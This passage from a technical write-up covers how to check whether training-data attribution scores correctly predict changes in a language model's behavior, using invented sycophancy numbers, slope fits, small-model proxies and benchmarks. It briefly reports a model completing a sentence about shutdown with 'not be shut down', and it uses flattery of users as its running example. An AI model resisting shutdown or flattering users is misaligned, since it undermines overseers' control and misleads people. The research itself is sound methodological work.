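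The estimate of training noise is uncertain. With five seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With twelve seeds, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 times.

The judge's errors also affect the measured change in behavior. If a judge misses 10% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the true rate, so a true drop of 5 points looks like 4. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that averaging over several judges reduced the variance more than any other single change in its analyses of evaluations with language-model judges.

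### Slope, intercept and scatter

The predicted change for a removed set is the sum of the predicted effects of its members. The fitted line is

measured change = intercept + slope × predicted change

If the predicted and measured changes are both in percentage points, a slope of 1 means the predictions are the right size on average, as MAGIC's predictions of loss nearly were. A slope of 0.05 means the predictions are 20 times too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. A negative slope means the scores have the wrong sign. If the predictions are in units of log-probability and the measurements are behavior rates, the slope also converts between the units, and a value of 1 has no special meaning.

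The intercept is the change to expect when the predicted change is zero. Random sets largely determine it, because their positive and negative scores nearly cancel. A large negative intercept suggests that deleting data weakens the behavior regardless of the scores, perhaps because the model becomes a worse chatbot. This effect may grow with the number of examples removed. Checking whether the measured change is further from zero for large random sets than for small ones would help test this.

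The scatter is the typical distance of the points from the line. If the scatter is no larger than the training noise measured on unchanged data, the remaining errors in the predictions are too small to detect. If it is clearly larger, the sum of the scores leaves out something that matters, such as interactions between examples.

A rank correlation cannot replace the slope, because it stays the same when every prediction is multiplied by 20. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore reports a raw R² next to the rank correlation. The raw R² compares the predictions with the reference changes without fitting a line first, so predictions on the wrong scale get a low value.

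Training noise pulls a correlation toward zero, as it does with the LDS, but it makes the slope less precise without biasing it. Errors in the attribution scores do flatten the slope, because the method overestimates some examples and so ranks them at the top. With a fixed number of training runs, testing many sets twice each estimates the slope about as precisely as testing a few sets twelve times each. Testing many sets also shows whether the slope differs between kinds of data.

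### A good ranking with a slope of 0.05

The following numbers are invented. A chatbot fine-tuned on 20,000 examples flatters its users in 45% of its answers. The attribution method uses a measurement function built from graded answers, so its predictions are in percentage points. Each training run's model gives 2,000 responses to the same set of questions, and the measured rate of flattery varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The average over twelve runs therefore has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.7 points.

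| Examples removed | Predicted change (points) | Measured change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | −110 | −5.4 |
| Top 10% | −70 | −4.6 |
| Top 5% | −40 | −2.1 |
| Random 20% | −4 | −1.1 |
| Random 10% | −2 | +0.3 |
| Random 5% | −1 | −0.6 |
| Bottom 5% | +34 | +0.9 |
| Bottom 10% | +60 | +3.4 |
| Bottom 20% | +92 | +4.0 |

The rank correlation is high, at 0.98, but the raw R² is about −350, and the first prediction is impossible because a rate of 45% cannot fall by 110 points. A least-squares fit gives a slope of 0.05 and an intercept of −0.35. The data points typically lie 0.6 from the fitted line, which is not much more than training noise would produce.

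To forecast the effect of a new removal, we multiply its predicted change by 0.05 and subtract 0.35. For a set with a predicted change of −60, the forecast is −3.4 points. The 95% interval for an average over twelve runs is roughly −4.9 to −1.8. A single retraining run could produce anything from almost no change to a drop of nearly 7 points.

On this line, the 3-point threshold corresponds to a predicted drop of 53 points, so the developer would have to remove between the top 5% and the top 10% of examples by score. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples have an average predicted effect of 0.04 points each, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.002. These examples do contribute to the flattery, but removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference.

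### Where the forecast stops holding

A line through nine points is easy to obtain, especially for a researcher who can still adjust the damping, the normalization and the sizes of the sets. The line has to predict removals that had no part in choosing any of these. Suppose the developer tries four more:

| New removal | Predicted change | Forecast from the line | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
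| A random half of the top 20% | −55 | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| The top 20% except the top 5% | −70 | −3.9 | −4.3 |
| A random half of the bottom 20% | +46 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| 600 nearly identical replies to one kind of request | −15 | −1.1 | −6.0 |

The first three forecasts are within the noise, but the last is wrong by almost 5 points. Each of the 600 replies has a small score because the other 599 are similar enough to replace it, as with the ten identical points in the line-fitting example. The developer can trust the line for sets picked by rank but not for whole clusters of similar examples.

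The forecast can also fail for larger removals. Removing the top 80% of examples leaves only the bottom fifth. The scores of the middle 60% add up to only 2 points, so the predicted change for this removal is −112, and the line forecasts a drop of 6 points. But if the rate depends on the average strength of the remaining examples, as it roughly did for the bad advice, the drop would be larger. Removing the bottom fifth raised the rate by 4 points, which implies that this fifth is 16 points below the average. Training on it alone would then lower the rate by 16 points rather than the forecast 6.

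The slope also applies only to one behavior, one model, one dataset and one way of altering the data, so replacing responses requires fitting a separate line.

Even a correct forecast describes only the average outcome. *f-INE* (2025) compares two training examples with the same average effect: removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs. A developer who retrains once should remove the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best may gain more from removing the second.

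### Smaller models and shorter runs

The invented example takes 120 training runs for the line and 48 more for the new removals. That many runs is practical for small adapters but not for pretraining a large model. One alternative is to run the experiment on a smaller model.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were much less reliable on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, both question-answering sets.

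Attribution scores also transferred from small networks to large ones. On ImageNet, scores from image networks up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19 for the large network, compared with 0.21 for the large network's own scores. But 0.21 is low, so this mostly shows that the small networks' scores are about as inaccurate as the large network's.

Small models can also mislead when the training settings are wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 on two versions of a web dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better. They explain this with the change in test loss after one training step of size η:

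change in loss ≈ −η · a + (η²/2) · b

Here a measures how well the dataset's gradient aligns with the test data's gradient, and b measures the curvature of the test loss along the dataset's gradient. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 1. With a step of 0.01, the first lowers the loss more, by 0.0098 compared with 0.0080. With a step of 0.2, the second lowers it more, by 0.14 compared with 0.12.

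Their remedy is to train the small model with a tiny learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a small GPT-2 and a carefully tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95. But the tiny learning rate also makes the effects of data much smaller than in normal training. The method can help a developer choose between datasets, but a slope measured this way would probably not apply to the full model.

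All of these results concern losses over whole datasets, so they don't show whether a small model has the same habit as a large one and loses it when the same data is removed. In the bad-advice experiments, scores from one model worked less well for choosing another model's data, which is a reason for caution.

The tail-patch test takes even less compute, since it only trains the finished model a little further. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses it as its main test and validates it by retraining from scratch without the highest-scoring examples.

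### Simulating subsets with STRIDE

Dagli and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, STRIDE, works as follows:

1. Assign every training example to several random subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small correction to the finished model's outputs, computed from its activations. The correction makes the examples in that subset more probable while leaving predictions on other examples mostly unchanged.
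3. Apply each correction in turn and record how the loss on the query changes.
4. Find a small set of training examples whose membership in the subsets explains these changes.

If the loss on a query changes only under the corrections for subsets 3, 8 and 20, and a single example belongs to exactly those three, that example gets a high score. This works only if a few examples account for most of the effect, which is doubtful for behaviors with thousands of interchangeable causes. The method also never trains a model on the subsets, so each correction only estimates the effect of that training.

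For pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the scores had an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18, slightly better than earlier methods. Scoring 500 queries on the largest model took about 10 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 116 hours for the strongest competing method. On fine-tuned models, the LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, but the highest value came from a test with only five subsets.

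The evidence on the size of effects is weaker. Dagli and colleagues trained the pretrained models for a few more steps on either the highest-scoring examples or random ones. The resulting changes in the query's log-probability differed by at most 0.0125, and in 2 of 12 cases the difference had the wrong sign. In several tests, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the probability of the original answer more than removing random ones, but these tests used small image and tabular models.

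In one example, OLMo 2 7B completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "not be shut down". STRIDE's top match was a legal guide for federal contractors during a government shutdown. Only a removal test could show whether the guide affected the completion or merely shares a word with it.

### Testing scores by what they are used for

Another way to save compute is to test the scores on a practical task instead of measuring their general accuracy. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three such tasks, and it includes simple methods that do not estimate influence.

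The first task is choosing training data. A one-billion-parameter model was trained a little further on selected web text. It averaged 49.8% across seven tests when the text was chosen at random and 50.3% when it was chosen by gradient similarity. Text chosen by keyword search also gave 50.3%, with about a tenth of the compute, and text chosen by a classifier that rates educational value gave 50.6%. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for MMLU, scored between 59.4% and 60.9% with three random selections of data, and 60.0% with data chosen by LESS, an attribution method based on gradient similarity.

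The second task is finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They then made it harder by adding safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples. The attribution scores and representation similarity in this table come from Llama 3.1 8B:

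| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Attribution did better at the third task, finding the training texts behind a fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the texts, such as Microsoft with Google, to keep keyword search from scoring well just by matching shared words. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity then ranked 58% of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with 55% for representation similarity and 24% for keyword search.

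A developer can use results like these to choose a method for a given task, but not to predict how much removing data would change a behavior. The results also show why a paper needs simple baselines. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by its usefulness for pretraining decisions, compared with alternatives on the same budget. It also argues that attribution's contribution is to explain why some data work better.

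### Settings that change the scores

A slope applies only to the settings that produced the scores. If halving the damping doubles every score, it also halves the slope, although the ranking stays the same. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang and colleagues found that more damping tripled one method's LDS. They also computed scores at different points in training. Scores computed after five passes through the data worked best for a small network on MNIST but poorly for an image network on two classes of CIFAR. Sometimes a later point in training gave worse scores than an earlier one.

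One method chooses the damping without retraining, using a quantity computed from the gradients, and it worked well in most of the reported tests. But it aims for a high linear datamodeling score (LDS), so it does not set the scale of the predictions. The selection step can matter too. Jiao and colleagues added randomness when choosing pretraining data to keep the selection varied, and found that the wrong amount could make an attribution method do worse than random selection.

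### What to report beside the scores

A paper that uses attribution scores to explain or change a behavior should report:

- the measurement function, its units and sign, and the damping, normalization and model checkpoint behind the scores
- the behavior rate before and after each removal, with the judge and the numbers of questions, responses and training runs
- the variation between seeds on unchanged data, and the smallest change the test could detect
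- the effects of removing top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random sets of each size
- the slope, intercept and scatter, with their uncertainty, and the errors on removals left out of the fit
- the results of a keyword search or a language-model judge given the same compute
- at least one measure of general quality, to show whether a removal changed the behavior or damaged the model
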